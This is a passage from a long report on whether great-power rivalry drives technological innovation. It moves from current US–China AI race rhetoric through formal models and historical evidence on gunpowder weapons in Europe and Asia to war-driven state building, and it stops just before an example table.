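# Great-power rivalry and technological innovation, from gunpowder to AI

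## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Great-power rivalry is lasting competition, in war or peace, between states strong enough to threaten one another. Many politicians, and a fair number of historians and political scientists, believe that this rivalry makes countries more inventive. This old belief matters more now that the United States and China are competing over artificial intelligence (AI).

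American and Chinese leaders have both expressed this idea. In November 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a national programme to apply AI to scientific research. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), describes a race for technological dominance and calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. In March 2025 a journalist asked China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, about the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Wang replied that outsiders had never stopped trying to hold back Chinese space science and chip making, and that "where there is suppression, there is innovation", according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs transcript, *Foreign Minister Wang Yi Meets the Press* (2025).

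Trump and Wang made slightly different claims. For Trump, the race was a reason to make an effort, which would produce the inventions. Wang came close to treating foreign pressure as enough by itself to produce them.

### Amount, direction and institutions

"Rivalry drives innovation" can mean at least three things. The first is that a country, or the world, invents more than it would have without the rivalry. The second is that the same scientists and money go to different problems, producing more rockets and fewer washing machines. The third is that governments under threat reform their institutions (schools, patent laws, research agencies, tax systems), in which case the inventions may follow decades later or never.

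Any of these can be true while the others are false, and people often offer evidence for one as if it proved another. The Manhattan Project is very good evidence about direction, since physicists who would otherwise have done something else built a bomb. It does not show whether the world had more inventions in 1950 than it would have had if it had been at peace. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, is one advocate of the institutional version. He told a congressional committee in July 2026 that the United States was no longer the only scientific superpower and needed "new focus and reforms" (ChinaTechNews.com, *US pushes AI science race against China*, 2026). He wanted more flexible federal research and closer links between discovery and manufacturing.

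In this report, a great power is a state that can threaten the strongest other states of its time and can be threatened by them. Two states are rivals when each treats the other as a main threat over a long period, so a brief trade dispute does not count. Innovation is the first development and use of a new technology or form of organisation. Diffusion is the spread of an existing technology to the people, firms and states that can use it.

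The distinction between innovation and diffusion matters here because most countries rely mainly on foreign technology. *Technological Change and the International System* (2021), by the political scientist Helen Milner and the data journalist Sondre Solstad, cites estimates that seven countries did about 84 percent of the world's research spending in 1995, and that for most countries foreign technology accounts for around 90 percent or more of the productivity growth that comes from technology. Productivity here means total factor productivity, or output per unit of labour and capital together. For most states, then, a foreign threat can change how fast they adopt foreign inventions but can do little to their own rate of invention.

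A general-purpose technology, such as electricity or the computer, is one that most industries can use. Its benefits tend to come late because firms have to reorganize their work around it, so a study that stops ten years after a war may miss most of them. A spillover is a benefit of research that reaches people or firms who did not pay for it. *Tech-Politik*, which the Washington think tank CSIS based on talks with five historians, cites the original Google search engine, which Larry Page and others developed as graduate students on a grant from the Pentagon's research agency and the National Science Foundation.

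### How rivalry could speed innovation

Rivalry can most obviously increase research through public funding, because legislators who would not vote for research on its merits may vote for it when a rival is spending more. Roger Pielke Jr., in *China and the Endless Frontier* (2026), calls keeping pace with China a common justification for federal research funding, and cites members of Congress and a Washington think tank that used it in 2025 and 2026. Talk of a race does not always bring money, though. Scientific American pointed out that Trump's order had no defined budget and arrived while federal agencies were cutting research grants heavily. By July 2026 Kratsios could point to more than $5 billion in commitments from over 15 agencies. Such commitments could be new money or existing money relabeled, and only new money supports the claim that rivalry increases research.

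Governments also buy new technologies. The early versions of most technologies are expensive and unreliable, so few private customers want them. An army that cares more about performance than price will buy them anyway. This gives the maker revenue and a chance at learning by doing, which means improving a product through making it rather than through planned research. The historians at CSIS credit such purchases with a large part in the growth of Silicon Valley, where the government bought computing technology long before there was a commercial market.

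Rivalry can also create urgency. A feared deadline can make officials fund several approaches at once, tolerate waste and skip layers of approval. Jared Isaacman, the head of NASA, was referring to this kind of speed when he recalled that the agency once went from Apollo 7 to the first Moon landing in nine months. According to Newsweek's *NASA Chief Warns China Is Closing Gap in ‘New Space Race’*, he wants to cut bureaucracy and speed up decisions without compromising safety. The benefit of urgency is easy to overrate. If a crash programme delivers in 1945 a device that someone would have built by 1950, the programme should be credited with five extra years of use, which may be very valuable, but not with the whole invention.

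Rivals also copy each other. One state's success shows that a technology can work, and gives the other a target and sometimes a blueprint. Joseph Stalin said in 1931 that the Soviet Union was 50 or 100 years behind the advanced countries and had ten years to catch up or go under. Copying is diffusion, at least at first, but it becomes innovation when the copier can't get the original parts or designs and has to find another way to the same result. This is roughly what Wang says China has done.

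Scholars have worked out the last mechanism, domestic politics, in more detail than the rest. New technology hurts people who own or operate the old kind, and they lobby against it. Milner and Solstad cite an estimate by the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn that lobbying accounts for half of the observed variation in how technologies spread. The political scientist Mark Taylor argues that new technology gets through when governments fear foreign threats more than trouble at home and so override these lobbies. He calls this "creative insecurity."

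Milner and Solstad turn the idea into a formal model. A government chooses a level of support *s* for a new technology, from 0 (block it) to 1 (back it fully). Firms that own the old technology offer political support in return for a low *s*, and consumers do the same for a high one. All three lose something if the country loses an international dispute, and a higher *s* makes losing less likely. The government then settles on the *s* that maximises

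$$3V(s;\tau) + g_f(s) + g_c(s)$$

where *g_f* is what firms get from the technology (it falls as *s* rises), *g_c* is what consumers get (it rises), and *V* is the expected payoff from disputes, which enters three times because the government, the firms and the consumers all care about it. The term τ stands for how competitive the international system is. It equals *p*/γ, the chance of a dispute divided by the spread of strength among possible opponents. When strength is very uneven, most disputes have an obvious winner, the weaker side backs down, and a little more technology changes nothing. When opponents are close to equal, a little more technology can decide the matter. So a higher τ makes each extra unit of *s* worth more, and the government supports the technology more strongly even though neither lobby has changed its view of the technology itself.

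The conclusion depends on the premise that the technology helps in disputes. That is easy to accept for railways but harder for television sets, and Milner and Solstad test the model with data that include both.

### What rivalry costs

Rivalry can also slow innovation. Talent is the scarcest input, because a government can double its research budget in a year but needs much longer to train twice as many engineers. In the meantime, the extra money draws people away from civilian work. Spending can heavily favor the military. In the early 1950s, according to CSIS, the US Department of Defense spent about $1 billion on its own research, or 90 percent of all federal research funding, while the new civilian National Science Foundation had $3.5 million.

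Secrecy does a different kind of damage. It blocks spillovers, because people cannot build on results they are not allowed to read. Trump's Genesis order invites universities and companies to work with government laboratories, but it requires these partners to comply with classification rules and with export controls, which ban the sale of listed goods, software or services to foreign buyers or require a license for it.

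War destroys laboratories, factories and people. Milner and Solstad find that countries adopted technology more slowly in the year after a civil war, by 0.7 or 0.8 percentage points, but they find no clear effect for wars between states. The lack of a clear effect would make sense if wartime effort and destruction roughly cancelled out, though their figures do not measure the two separately.

Finally, rivals stop trading and talking, so each loses access to the other's suppliers, students and published work. Third countries may lose access too. The United States and the Soviet Union, despite their hostility, cooperated to keep nuclear technology from spreading. Wang seems to accept that lost access is a drawback. He credited suppression with producing innovation, but in the same answer he warned that decoupling would lead to "self-isolation".

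### Selection among states

All of the mechanisms above need a government that notices a threat and responds to it. The political scientist Allan Dafoe has proposed an argument that can work without one. He calls it military–economic adaptationism, and it resembles natural selection.

Suppose some technologies make the states that adopt them richer or better armed. States differ in whether they adopt them, for reasons that may have nothing to do with strategy, such as religion, the tastes of a court or the strength of a guild. Over time the adopters conquer, outgrow or intimidate the others, which either disappear or give in and copy them. Although each society makes real choices, competition removes most of its options, so nearly every surviving state eventually has the useful technologies, whatever its people would have preferred.

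The argument is about many states over the long run, so one country could refuse a weapon for a century without contradicting it, especially if its neighbours were weak or distant. It also explains adoption better than invention, since a technology has to exist before competition can favour the states that have it. "Useful" here means useful for winning, so a technology can spread this way even if everybody would be better off without it. The argument therefore matters to anyone who hopes states will agree not to build something.

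It is still unclear how strong the selection is. States die much less often than firms do, and conquest has been rare since 1945, so in recent decades useful technologies must have spread mostly through imitation and fear. The theory also becomes circular, and impossible to disprove, if the only evidence that a technology was useful is that its owners survived. A proper test needs an independent measure of usefulness, such as performance in battle or output per worker.

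### Why proof is hard

Technology may cause rivalry. Rapid industrialisation gives a country the means to threaten others, and they start to treat it as a threat. Anyone who then sees rivalry and invention together could wrongly conclude that the rivalry caused the invention.

The broadest attempt to deal with this is Milner and Solstad's own test, which covers twenty technologies in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. They measure competition with an index of how concentrated power is among states, which is 0 if all states have equal shares of the world's population, arms, steel and energy use, and 1 if a single state has everything. A fall of 0.04 in the index, one standard deviation, went with a rise in the yearly growth of technology use per person from 4.26 to 5.6 percent. They also tested whether past changes in one series help to forecast the other, and found that changes in concentration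 came before changes in adoption.

This evidence is useful, but it has limits that matter for the AI debate. The index has one value a year for the whole world, so the study's roughly 80,000 observations contain at most 188 separate values of it. The result holds when the study uses only the 188 yearly averages, but anything else that changed slowly over the same two centuries, such as trade, energy prices or rebuilding after wars, could still be mistaken for an effect of competition. The study measures the adoption of technology, so it doesn't show whether anyone invented more. Most awkwardly, it classes the Cold War as a time of highly concentrated power, which means that the period politicians cite most often counts as one of weak competition. The study tests the effect of power spread across many states, which is different from a contest between two superpowers.

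People also tend to choose famous examples. They often cite the atomic bomb and the Moon landing, but not rivalries that produced little innovation or inventions that arose without rivalry. Correcting this case-selection bias requires counting all four combinations: rivalry with and without a surge of invention, and no rivalry with and without one. Even in a famous case, rivalry may have mattered less than people assume. Historians at CSIS found that virtually all the American reforms that people credit to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957, were in preparation before the launch. Each case needs a counterfactual, an account of what would have happened without the rivalry, and popular histories rarely supply one.

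Rivalry and government spending also tend to occur together. If the same spending would have produced the same inventions in peacetime, then the spending is the cause, and a country could get the benefits without the hostility. But if legislators approve the money only when they fear a rival, rivalry is still an indirect cause.

A test also needs a measure of innovation. Patents record inventions that somebody wanted to publish and protect, so they miss secret weapons and most changes in organisation. Productivity reflects the use of technology in the economy, so it can rise just because existing inventions spread, and a better missile hardly affects it. A military research programme could succeed completely and have almost no effect on either measure for twenty years. Milner and Solstad instead count things such as kilometres of railway and telephones per person, which tracks adoption well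 but does not capture invention.

### Comparing industries before and after a shock

Much of the best evidence comes from natural experiments, which are events that expose some places or industries to a cause but not other, similar ones. For example, a war scare might lead a government to spend heavily on radio research and ignore furniture.

| Industry | Patents a year before | Patents a year after | Change |
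|---|---|---|---|
| Radio (exposed) | 100 | 160 | +60 |
| Furniture (unexposed) | 100 | 120 | +20 |

Radio patents rose by 60 after the scare. Furniture patents, which the scare did not boost, rose by 20, perhaps because the whole economy was growing. Radio would probably have shared in that growth, so subtracting the 20 gives an estimated effect of 40, rather than the 60 from a simple before-and-after comparison. Economists call this a difference-in-differences estimate. It depends on the assumption that the two industries would have grown alike without the scare, so a careful researcher checks whether they did in earlier years.

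It also depends on the shock having no effect on furniture, and this assumption is a bigger problem for the question of rivalry. The next table keeps the observed figures the same and varies only the figures both industries would have reached without the scare.

| Patents in each industry without the scare | True effect on radio | True effect on furniture | True effect on the total | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
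| 120 | +40 | 0 | +40 | 40 |
| 140 | +20 | −20 | 0 | 40 |
| 110 | +50 | +10 | +60 | 40 |

In the middle row, radio firms hired away the furniture industry's engineers. The scare moved 20 patents from one industry to the other and added none, yet the estimate is 40. In the bottom row, furniture makers picked up useful ideas from radio research, and the estimate is too low. The method is therefore good at detecting a change in the direction of innovation, but much less good at measuring a change in the total unless the researcher can also trace where the people and ideas went. It is even weaker at measuring the effects of institutions. A new school system or patent law affects radio and furniture alike, so the subtraction removes its effect, and the researcher has to compare whole countries, of which there are far fewer.

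## Warring rulers and gunpowder weapons, 1300 to 1800

Gunpowder and the gun came from China, and by the sixteenth century armies across Europe and Asia used them. By 1800, though, western European states were making the best guns in the world and had conquered about 35 percent of the globe. Historians since Edward Gibbon, in the eighteenth century, have attributed this to rivalry. In probably the best-known modern version, Paul Kennedy's, Europe's constant wars drove an arms race, while its competitive markets encouraged military innovation and stopped any one country from building an empire.

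Rivalry between states has not always led to innovation. States in southeast Asia fought each other in the eighteenth century, and states in Latin America did so in the nineteenth, without inventing much. Competition in general does not guarantee progress either. French farmers, for example, competed with one another for centuries and hardly became more productive. The economic historian Philip Hoffman (2011) raised these cases in *Prices, the military revolution, and western Europe's comparative advantage in violence* against the simple argument that rivalry alone produces innovation. His own explanation, developed at length in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015), still treats rivalry as the cause but specifies what kind of rivalry is needed.

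### War as a tournament

Economists call a contest a tournament when only the winner gets a prize. Governments still use tournaments to choose who will build a new fighter jet. Hoffman thinks European kings were in a similar contest. Victory brought glory and revenue from conquered land. Kings had learned from childhood to seek glory in war, and the king of a major state risked little personally if he lost.

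The model has two rulers who might fight over a prize worth *P*. To fight at all, a ruler has to pay a fixed cost *b*, for things like a navy, fortresses and a supply system. He then decides how many units of military resources to mobilise, *z*₁ for one ruler and *z*₂ for the other. Each unit costs them *c*₁ and *c*₂ respectively, with *c*₁ the lower. These costs are political as well as financial, since a king who raises taxes may face a revolt or have to give his nobles something in return. A ruler's chance of winning equals his share of all the resources on the field, so ruler *i* can expect to gain

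$$P\,\frac{z_i}{z_1+z_2}-c_i z_i-b$$

Each ruler picks the *z* that makes this as large as possible, given what the other does. He keeps adding units until the extra chance of winning, multiplied by *P*, is worth no more than the unit costs him. When both do this, the total they mobilise is

$$z_1+z_2=\frac{P}{c_1+c_2}$$

and the higher-cost ruler wins with probability *c*₁/(*c*₁ + *c*₂). His expected gain works out as *P* times the square of that probability, minus *b*. He fights only if the result is at least zero, which gives the condition for war:

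$$P\ge b\left(1+\frac{c_2}{c_1}\right)^2$$

The lower-cost ruler always expects to gain at least as much as his opponent, so he is willing to fight whenever his opponent is. If the opponent stays out, the lower-cost ruler takes the prize and neither of them mobilises anything.

Suppose the prize is worth 100 and the fixed cost is 10.

| Unit costs of the two rulers | Smallest prize that leads to war | War? | Total resources mobilised |
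|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 40 | Yes | 50 |
| 1 and 3 | 160 | No | 0 |
| 5 and 5 | 40 | Yes | 10 |

With costs of 1 each, both rulers mobilise 25 units and have an even chance of winning. Each expects 50 from the prize, pays 35 and comes out 15 ahead. If one ruler's costs rise to 3, his chance of winning falls to one in four. He would then expect 25 from a war that costs him 28.75, so he gives in. Both rulers in the last row find it hard to raise taxes. They are evenly matched, so they fight as readily as the rulers with costs of 1, and each bears the same burden of 35, but they mobilise only a fifth as many resources.

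Rulers also learn by fighting. Each unit of resources they use in a war gives them one draw from a distribution of possible improvements, so the evenly matched rulers get 50 draws per war if their costs are low and 10 if their costs are high. A draw might be a gunner trying a shorter barrel or a captain lining up his musketeers differently. Most draws achieve little, but the best one is likely to be better when there are more of them. After the war, all the rulers copy the best design, and the next war starts from there. Where one ruler dominates, there are no draws, so rulers don't learn.

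Nobody in this version of the model sets out to do research, so better weapons are a by-product of war. The frequency of war depends on the ratio of the two costs, while the amount of learning depends on their level. Hoffman later extended the model to include peacetime research.

Even a permanent, well-funded rivalry runs into diminishing returns. Suppose each war yields 50 designs drawn at random from the same distribution, and armies keep the best design so far. The best of the first 100 designs is equally likely to come from either of the first two wars, so the second war has a one in two chance of improving on the first. By the same reasoning, the tenth war has a one in ten chance of producing a new best design. Improvement slows as the technology ages, unless spending rises or new knowledge from outside, such as better chemistry, makes new designs possible. This is one reason to think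 that war did more to improve guns, which were new in 1400, than mounted archery, which was more than two thousand years old.

### What guns cost

The model needs evidence that European weapons really did improve steadily, and Hoffman looked for it in prices. If the price of a cannon falls faster than the cost of the labour, metal, wood and capital that go into it, the makers must be getting more out of the same inputs. He collected prices from England, France and Frankfurt and estimated

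$$\ln\frac{p}{w_0}-\sum_i s_i\ln\frac{w_i}{w_0}=a-gt$$

where *p* is the price of the weapon, *w*₀ the wage of a skilled worker, *w*ᵢ the price of another input, *s*ᵢ that input's share of the total cost, *a* a constant and *t* the year. The left side is the price of the weapon relative to the cost of its ingredients. The rate at which it falls, *g*, is the growth of productivity.

Falling gun prices show rising productivity only if prices follow costs. If a monopoly had broken up, prices would have fallen without anyone becoming more productive. Charles I granted English gun makers a monopoly in 1631, but it had little force at first because village blacksmiths could make the common matchlock musket and importers could bring in others. In the French town of Saint-Étienne, a great many small workshops made the guns.

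Because the archives rarely give every input price for the same year, Hoffman also compared the prices of weapons with those of ordinary civilian goods that required similar materials and skills. He used spades for England and builders' lath nails for France.

| Weapon | Years | Number of prices in the comparison with civilian goods | Growth from input costs, % a year | Growth relative to civilian goods, % a year |
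|---|---|---|---|---|
| French artillery | 1463–1785 | 25 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| French muskets | 1475–1792 | 37 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| French gunpowder | 1359–1765 | 68 | – | 0.3 |
| English artillery | 1382–1439 | 10 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| English muskets | 1620–1678 | 7 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| English pistols | 1556–1706 | 12 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| English gunpowder | 1515–1791 | 62 | – | 0.8 |

These growth rates were high for the time. Productivity in large sectors of pre-industrial economies rarely grew by more than 0.1 percent a year for long, and in Britain as a whole it grew by between 0.1 and 0.35 percent a year during the industrial revolution. The fastest growth was in Frankfurt, where the productivity of handgun makers rose by 3 percent a year between 1399 and 1431. Frankfurt's metalworkers were learning to cast guns with less copper, even though early cannons often blew up and maimed the gunners.

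Prices also don't reflect most improvements in quality. Around 1600, French infantrymen fired an average of 0.2 successful shots a minute each, counting the pikemen, who had no guns. By 1750 they fired 2. On this measure, output per soldier grew by 1.5 percent a year. The flintlock, which replaced the matchlock's burning cord, accounts for only about 13 percent of the tenfold rise. Most of it came from the ramrod, the paper cartridge and the bayonet. The bayonet turned a musket into a short pike, so armies could give every foot soldier a gun.

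The individual estimates are less certain than the overall pattern. The English musket figure rests on only seven prices over 58 years, and neither estimate for French muskets is statistically distinguishable from zero. The French cannon prices are per kilogram, and during the seventeenth century foundries moved from bronze to cast iron, which was much cheaper per kilogram but needed a heavier gun. Some of the measured gain is therefore exaggerated. Hoffman calculates that if typical growth had been only 0.4 percent, estimates as high as the seven in the last column would occur by chance just 6 percent of the time. But this treats the seven as independent, and the four English ones all use the same spade prices. The method may also understate progress, because it leaves out ships, where Europe's lead was probably greatest, and the first years of most weapons, when costs usually fall fastest.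 It seems safe to say that European arms makers improved unusually fast for an unusually long time, but the evidence does not support an exact rate.

The evidence is mixed on whether improvement slows as a weapon ages. The highest growth rates come from the youngest weapons, in Frankfurt and in English artillery before 1440. But French firing rates imply growth of about 1.2 percent a year in the seventeenth century and 2.2 percent in the first half of the eighteenth, when guns had been in Europe for some four hundred years. The firing rates are based on round figures for shots and misfires, so the acceleration may not be exact, but they show no sign of a slowdown.

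### Was it more innovation, or only more weapons?

All of this is evidence about the direction of innovation. Talented people and a lot of money went into guns, and guns got better. Hoffman doubts that European economies gained overall. In 1752, a year of peace, France spent between 3 and 7 percent of its national income on the military, about the same range as the United States and the Soviet Union at the end of the Cold War. He judges that war destroyed so much capital and interrupted so much trade that the damage outweighed the progress in the arms industry. He asks whether western Europe industrialised quickly after 1815 partly because a century of relative peace let talent move to civilian work.

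War also had benefits. People may have learned things about metalworking from making guns that were useful elsewhere, navies protected merchant ships, and government borrowing for war helped to create financial markets. Britain probably got more of these benefits than its neighbours and less of the damage, because it escaped most of the fighting on land. Nobody has measured the benefits against the damage. In his later book, Hoffman linked military progress to the industrial revolution. The economic historian Jari Eloranta (2016), in a review otherwise full of praise, found this link harder to verify because military work also crowded out civilian work.

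The comparison with Asia rests on even less evidence. Hoffman could not find a long enough series of weapon prices for any Asian country to estimate productivity. He had two Chinese musket prices, from 1619 and 1630, both from Xu Guangqi, an official who wanted the army to adopt western arms against the Manchus. Relative to the price of food, these muskets cost three to nine times as much as English and French ones, but much of that gap exists because food was cheap in China. In silver, the 1619 musket cost about twice as much as an English one. The 1630 musket was more expensive, but it may have been a special weapon.

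Trade is better evidence that Europe was ahead. After the battle of Lepanto in 1571, Venetian founders examined the cannon they had captured from the Ottomans and decided the metal was too poor to reuse as it was, at a time when armies salvaged even the clothes of the dead. By one claim, some 2,000 Portuguese renegades and mercenaries were in India in 1565, and Europeans there sold weapons and taught tactics. In seventeenth-century China, emperors had Jesuit missionaries help with cannon. The Jesuits knew about guns only from books, and the Chinese craftsmen who did the casting were at least as good as Europe's. But the books explained how to design and test a cannon. Europeans had learned this by using cannon on each other, which fits the idea of learning through war rather well.

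### Four conditions and four other places

Eloranta summarizes the book's argument as four conditions for sustained military progress. Rulers must fight often, spend heavily, spend on gunpowder weapons rather than older ways of fighting, and face few obstacles to adopting innovations, including the enemy's. Western Europe met all four, helped by its division into many states and its rising taxes. If the theory is right, each place that fell behind should have lacked at least one.

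Japan is the clearest case. During its sixteenth-century civil wars, Japanese commanders developed volley fire, in which rows of musketeers take turns to shoot and reload, about 20 years before western Europeans did. The Tokugawa family then won the wars and ruled the whole country from 1603. With nobody left to fight, the development of guns more or less stopped. The people and the technology were the same before and after, so this is as near to a natural experiment as the period offers. However, the new regime also restricted gun making and contact with foreigners, and either restriction could have slowed invention on its own.

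China was at war for 56 percent of the years from 1500 to 1799, but only 3 percent if wars against nomads are excluded. The nomads of the northern steppe fought on horseback with bows, and slow, heavy guns were of little use against them. Cavalry was useful, but its weapons changed little until the repeating rifle. Chinese emperors therefore fought and spent without improving gunpowder weapons much. This explanation is reasonable, but someone who counted all wars equally would conclude from the same record that war does not produce innovation.

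The Ottoman Empire is harder for Hoffman to explain, because it fought European states directly, had a strong arms industry and could still threaten Vienna in 1683. Gábor Ágoston, a historian of Ottoman guns, thinks the European technical lead was minimal until the late seventeenth century, though he accepts that experts went from Europe to the Ottomans and not the other way. Hoffman attributes the eventual gap mainly to public finance. The sultans raised less revenue than their western rivals and needed part of it for cavalry and galleys. In his model this is a high unit cost, so a ruler can fight but cannot learn as fast as opponents who spend more.

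India in the eighteenth century had almost constant war among fairly equal states, but little invention came of it because rulers found it so politically difficult to raise and centralise taxes. They hired European officers and adopted European guns instead. Terrain and tactics also mattered. Indian armies relied on fast cavalry, against which guns were of limited use until Europeans brought lighter field artillery late in the century.

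India's history seriously weakens the claim that rivalry by itself produces innovation. It supports Hoffman's alternative less than it may seem to, because he uses four conditions to explain four failures, and a somewhat different condition is missing in each. A theory that flexible can fit most histories. It can be partly checked, however, because one part of it, the cost of mobilising resources, affects revenue per person, which historians can measure separately. European rulers did collect much more revenue per person, as Eloranta notes, though the figures for China and other Asian states are patchy. Eloranta also objects that Hoffman plays down how rulers paid for their wars. Dutch and British governments could borrow cheaply from their own merchants, which was a huge advantage by the end of the eighteenth century. Cheap credit could perhaps go into the model as a lower unit cost. Eloranta's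 other objection is that Hoffman neglects raw materials such as coal, which have no obvious place in the model.

The leading European powers fought less and less often between the sixteenth century and the late eighteenth, yet their weapons kept improving. If progress had depended on how often they fought, it should have slowed. Hoffman's tournament model can account for this because the chances to innovate depend on the resources spent on war, and a few expensive wars can provide more of them than many cheap ones. "Europe innovated because it was always at war" is therefore a wrong summary of his theory.

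### China's long peace

In *Ways of War*, a short account of the research behind his book *The Gunpowder Age* (2016), the historian Tonio Andrade puts more weight on the frequency of war. He thinks China was ahead of western Europe or level with it well into the eighteenth century, much later than most historians had believed. The Ming general Qi Jiguang (1528–1588) drilled his musketeers in advanced techniques some forty years before these seem to have appeared in Europe. Ming armies also replaced cavalry with infantry, gave more of their soldiers firearms and printed drill manuals in large numbers, changes that historians had treated as the marks of a European "Military Revolution".

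Andrade thinks China's own success ended this. In the 1750s the Qing dynasty destroyed the Zunghars, its last serious enemy on the steppe, and then dominated its region so completely that China had what looks like the least warlike period in its history. He calls the years from 1760 to 1839 the "Great Qing Peace". Chinese armies and weapons decayed while European ones improved, and Britain won the Opium War of 1839–42 easily. Andrade attributes that victory partly to British industrialisation but thinks the long peace may have mattered more.

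This is close to the tournament model's prediction for a ruler without equals, so Andrade and Hoffman disagree more about the dates than about the mechanism. Hoffman thinks China had fallen behind by the late seventeenth century at the latest. If China instead kept up until 1750, a large empire whose main enemies were nomads could advance gunpowder weapons for centuries, and Hoffman's reason for discounting China's wars against nomads looks weaker.

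Hoffman, Inkster and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Gunpowder Age*, a joint review with the same title as Andrade's book, that the book's coverage of about 800 years in both China and Europe makes it a challenge for any one scholar to assess. Reviewers have attacked both halves of the thesis. Part of the case for parity comes from clashes in which Chinese or Korean troops beat Dutch or Russian ones. These clashes never involved more than a couple of hundred Europeans, who were usually outnumbered, and Korean musketeers were responsible for much of the success in two of them. Designs and experts also travelled from Europe to China from the seventeenth century on, with very little going the other way. Andrade accepts that European fortresses were stronger and that Dutch ships sailed better against the wind. The evidence for early Chinese drill is stronger than the evidence for equality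 in guns and ships after 1650.

A more basic problem with the "Great Qing Peace" is that the Qing fought many wars during it. Qing armies invaded Burma repeatedly in the late 1760s and failed. From 1770 to 1776 the government committed more than 200,000 troops to the mountains of Jinchuan, in western Sichuan, and spent over 60 million taels of silver (a tael was a little more than an ounce). An invasion of Vietnam failed in 1788–89. The White Lotus rebellion of 1796–1805 cost another 120 million taels. Andrade does say that the peace was only relative, compared with an exceptionally bloody history. But these were large wars, some of them ended in humiliation, and the government did hardly anything to modernise its forces afterwards.

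A defender of the theory could answer that these were the wrong kind of war, because rebels and mountain chiefs were not near-equals who could replace the emperor as the region's leading ruler, and better field artillery would not have helped much against them. That answer is probably right, but it means that the frequency of war is no longer the explanation. Frequency does not explain other cases either. Prussia fought relatively little between 1816 and 1847 and later beat Austria and France. Central Asia never became a centre of military invention, despite its many wars.

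Low tax revenue is the other possible explanation. The Qing state collected a much smaller share of national income than western states did, and its military spending was a fraction of Britain's. Low taxes would have held back its armies even if it had faced an equal rival. But an emperor without equal rivals has little reason to fight his own landowners over taxes, so China's long dominance may have kept revenue low. Historians cannot separate the two explanations using China's history alone, because dominance and low taxes lasted through the same decades.

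### A test on 373 societies

Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2021) assembled a larger sample for *Rise of the war machines* from Seshat, a databank of historical and archaeological records. It covers 373 independent political units, from single villages to empires, which occupied 35 small areas around the world at some point in the nearly 10,000 years before the Industrial Revolution. For every area and century, they recorded which of 46 military technologies people were using. They sorted these into six groups (metals, projectiles, hand weapons, armour, transport animals and fortifications) and combined the groups into a single score. Then they checked which conditions in one century predicted the score in the next.

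The best predictor of an area's score was by far its own previous score. The second best was having iron and cavalry. A rise of one standard deviation in that measure went with a rise of 0.047 standard deviations in the score a century later. The corresponding figures were 0.039 for world population, 0.037 for speaking a language related to those of well-armed societies, and 0.027 for being close to the Silk Roads. Farm yields had a smaller effect that did not hold in all the checks. The full model accounts for 96 percent of the variation in the scores, mostly because they change slowly, and a version without the past scores and other such terms still accounts for 72 percent. The researchers were surprised that the size of a state and the sophistication of its government made no detectable difference.

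None of these variables measures rivalry, and the study doesn't count wars, record who threatened whom or estimate how evenly matched neighbours were. Turchin and colleagues use distance from the Silk Roads as a proxy for access to information, and suggest that it also reflects involvement in competition between states. The two are hard to separate. For example, Arabia adopted much of the Eurasian military package around 300 CE, as the Persian and Roman empires drew it into their trade, but those empires were also powerful potential enemies.

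The result for iron and cavalry is more suggestive. The researchers attribute it to arms races in which mounted archers from the steppe attacked farming societies, which responded with better armour, crossbows and walls, and then with their own cavalry. But iron would raise the score even without an enemy, because people can make many weapons from it. Geographical closeness to well-armed societies, about the best proxy in the data for having a dangerous neighbour, had no significant effect. The researchers leave more direct measures, such as the frequency and intensity of wars, to future work.

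The finding on world population has the same weakness as Milner and Solstad's index of concentrated power, because it relies on only one figure per century for the entire planet, or about a hundred figures in all.

The finding on government does not necessarily contradict Hoffman's view that the ability to tax is central, because the two studies measure different things. The Seshat score records only whether a society used a technology on a significant scale. It does not change if cannons fall to half the price, or if muskets misfire a third of the time instead of half. Nearly all the progress in Hoffman's price series consists of improvements like these. Like Milner and Solstad's data, the score also captures the spread of technology much better than its invention.

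## Foreign threats and the reform of states, 1500 to 1914

In Hoffman's tournament model, a ruler who can raise money cheaply learns faster from war than one who can't. The basic model takes that ability as given, but many social scientists think war itself produced it. If they are right, rivalry may have had its largest effect on institutions, and any benefit to invention could have come generations later.

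In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985), the sociologist Charles Tilly compared European rulers to racketeers who sell protection. A racketeer charges shopkeepers for safety from a danger that he partly creates. A king who picked fights with his neighbours and then taxed his subjects to defend them did much the same, except that people came to see it as legitimate.

In rough outline, a king who wants to fight needs money from people who would rather keep it. He disarms the local lords who might shield them, and he hires officials to count people, assess what they owe and collect it. Where he can't force people to pay, he bargains, and gives them courts or regular parliaments in return. The officials and the taxes stay after the war ends, so he can afford a bigger army next time. Kings who fail to do this lose land to those who succeed, and in this account modern states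 emerge without anyone setting out to build them.

But war is much older than the modern state. Medieval Europeans fought each other for centuries under kings who had few officials and lived largely off their own estates.

### Why war strengthened some states and broke others

Gennaioli and Voth (2015), in *State Capacity and Military Conflict*, argue that rulers had a strong reason to reform how they raised money only once war became so expensive that money began to decide who won. Cannon could knock down a medieval wall in hours, so from the fifteenth century on rulers had to pay for enormous new fortresses of earth and brick. Then they needed soldiers who drilled all year and, after 1650, permanent navies. Military costs regularly took up 80 percent or more of government spending.

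In their model, local nobles at first keep the taxes from their own districts. A ruler can take over collection district by district, starting where resistance is weakest, so each extra unit of revenue costs him more than the last. Raising revenue *R* costs *cR*², and *c* is higher in a country with deep regional, ethnic or religious divisions. The ruler then receives this revenue for two periods. With no threat of war, he maximises 2*R* − *cR*², so he chooses *R* = 1/*c*.

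Now suppose that war breaks out with probability θ. It uses up the first period's revenue, and in the second period the winner takes the revenue of both countries. A ruler's chance of winning is one half plus λ times his lead in revenue, so λ measures how much money matters in battle. His best choice becomes

$$R=\frac{1-\tfrac{3}{4}\theta}{c-\lambda\theta}$$

As war becomes more likely, the numerator falls because the ruler may lose whatever he builds, and the denominator falls because revenue helps him win. The threat of war raises revenue only if λ is greater than ¾*c*. A divided country has a higher *c*, so war must be more expensive before the threat makes its ruler build anything extra.

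In the example below, the chance of war is 40 percent, and *c* is 1 in the cohesive country and 1.2 in the divided one. Revenue is scaled so that the cohesive country would raise 100 if there were no threat.

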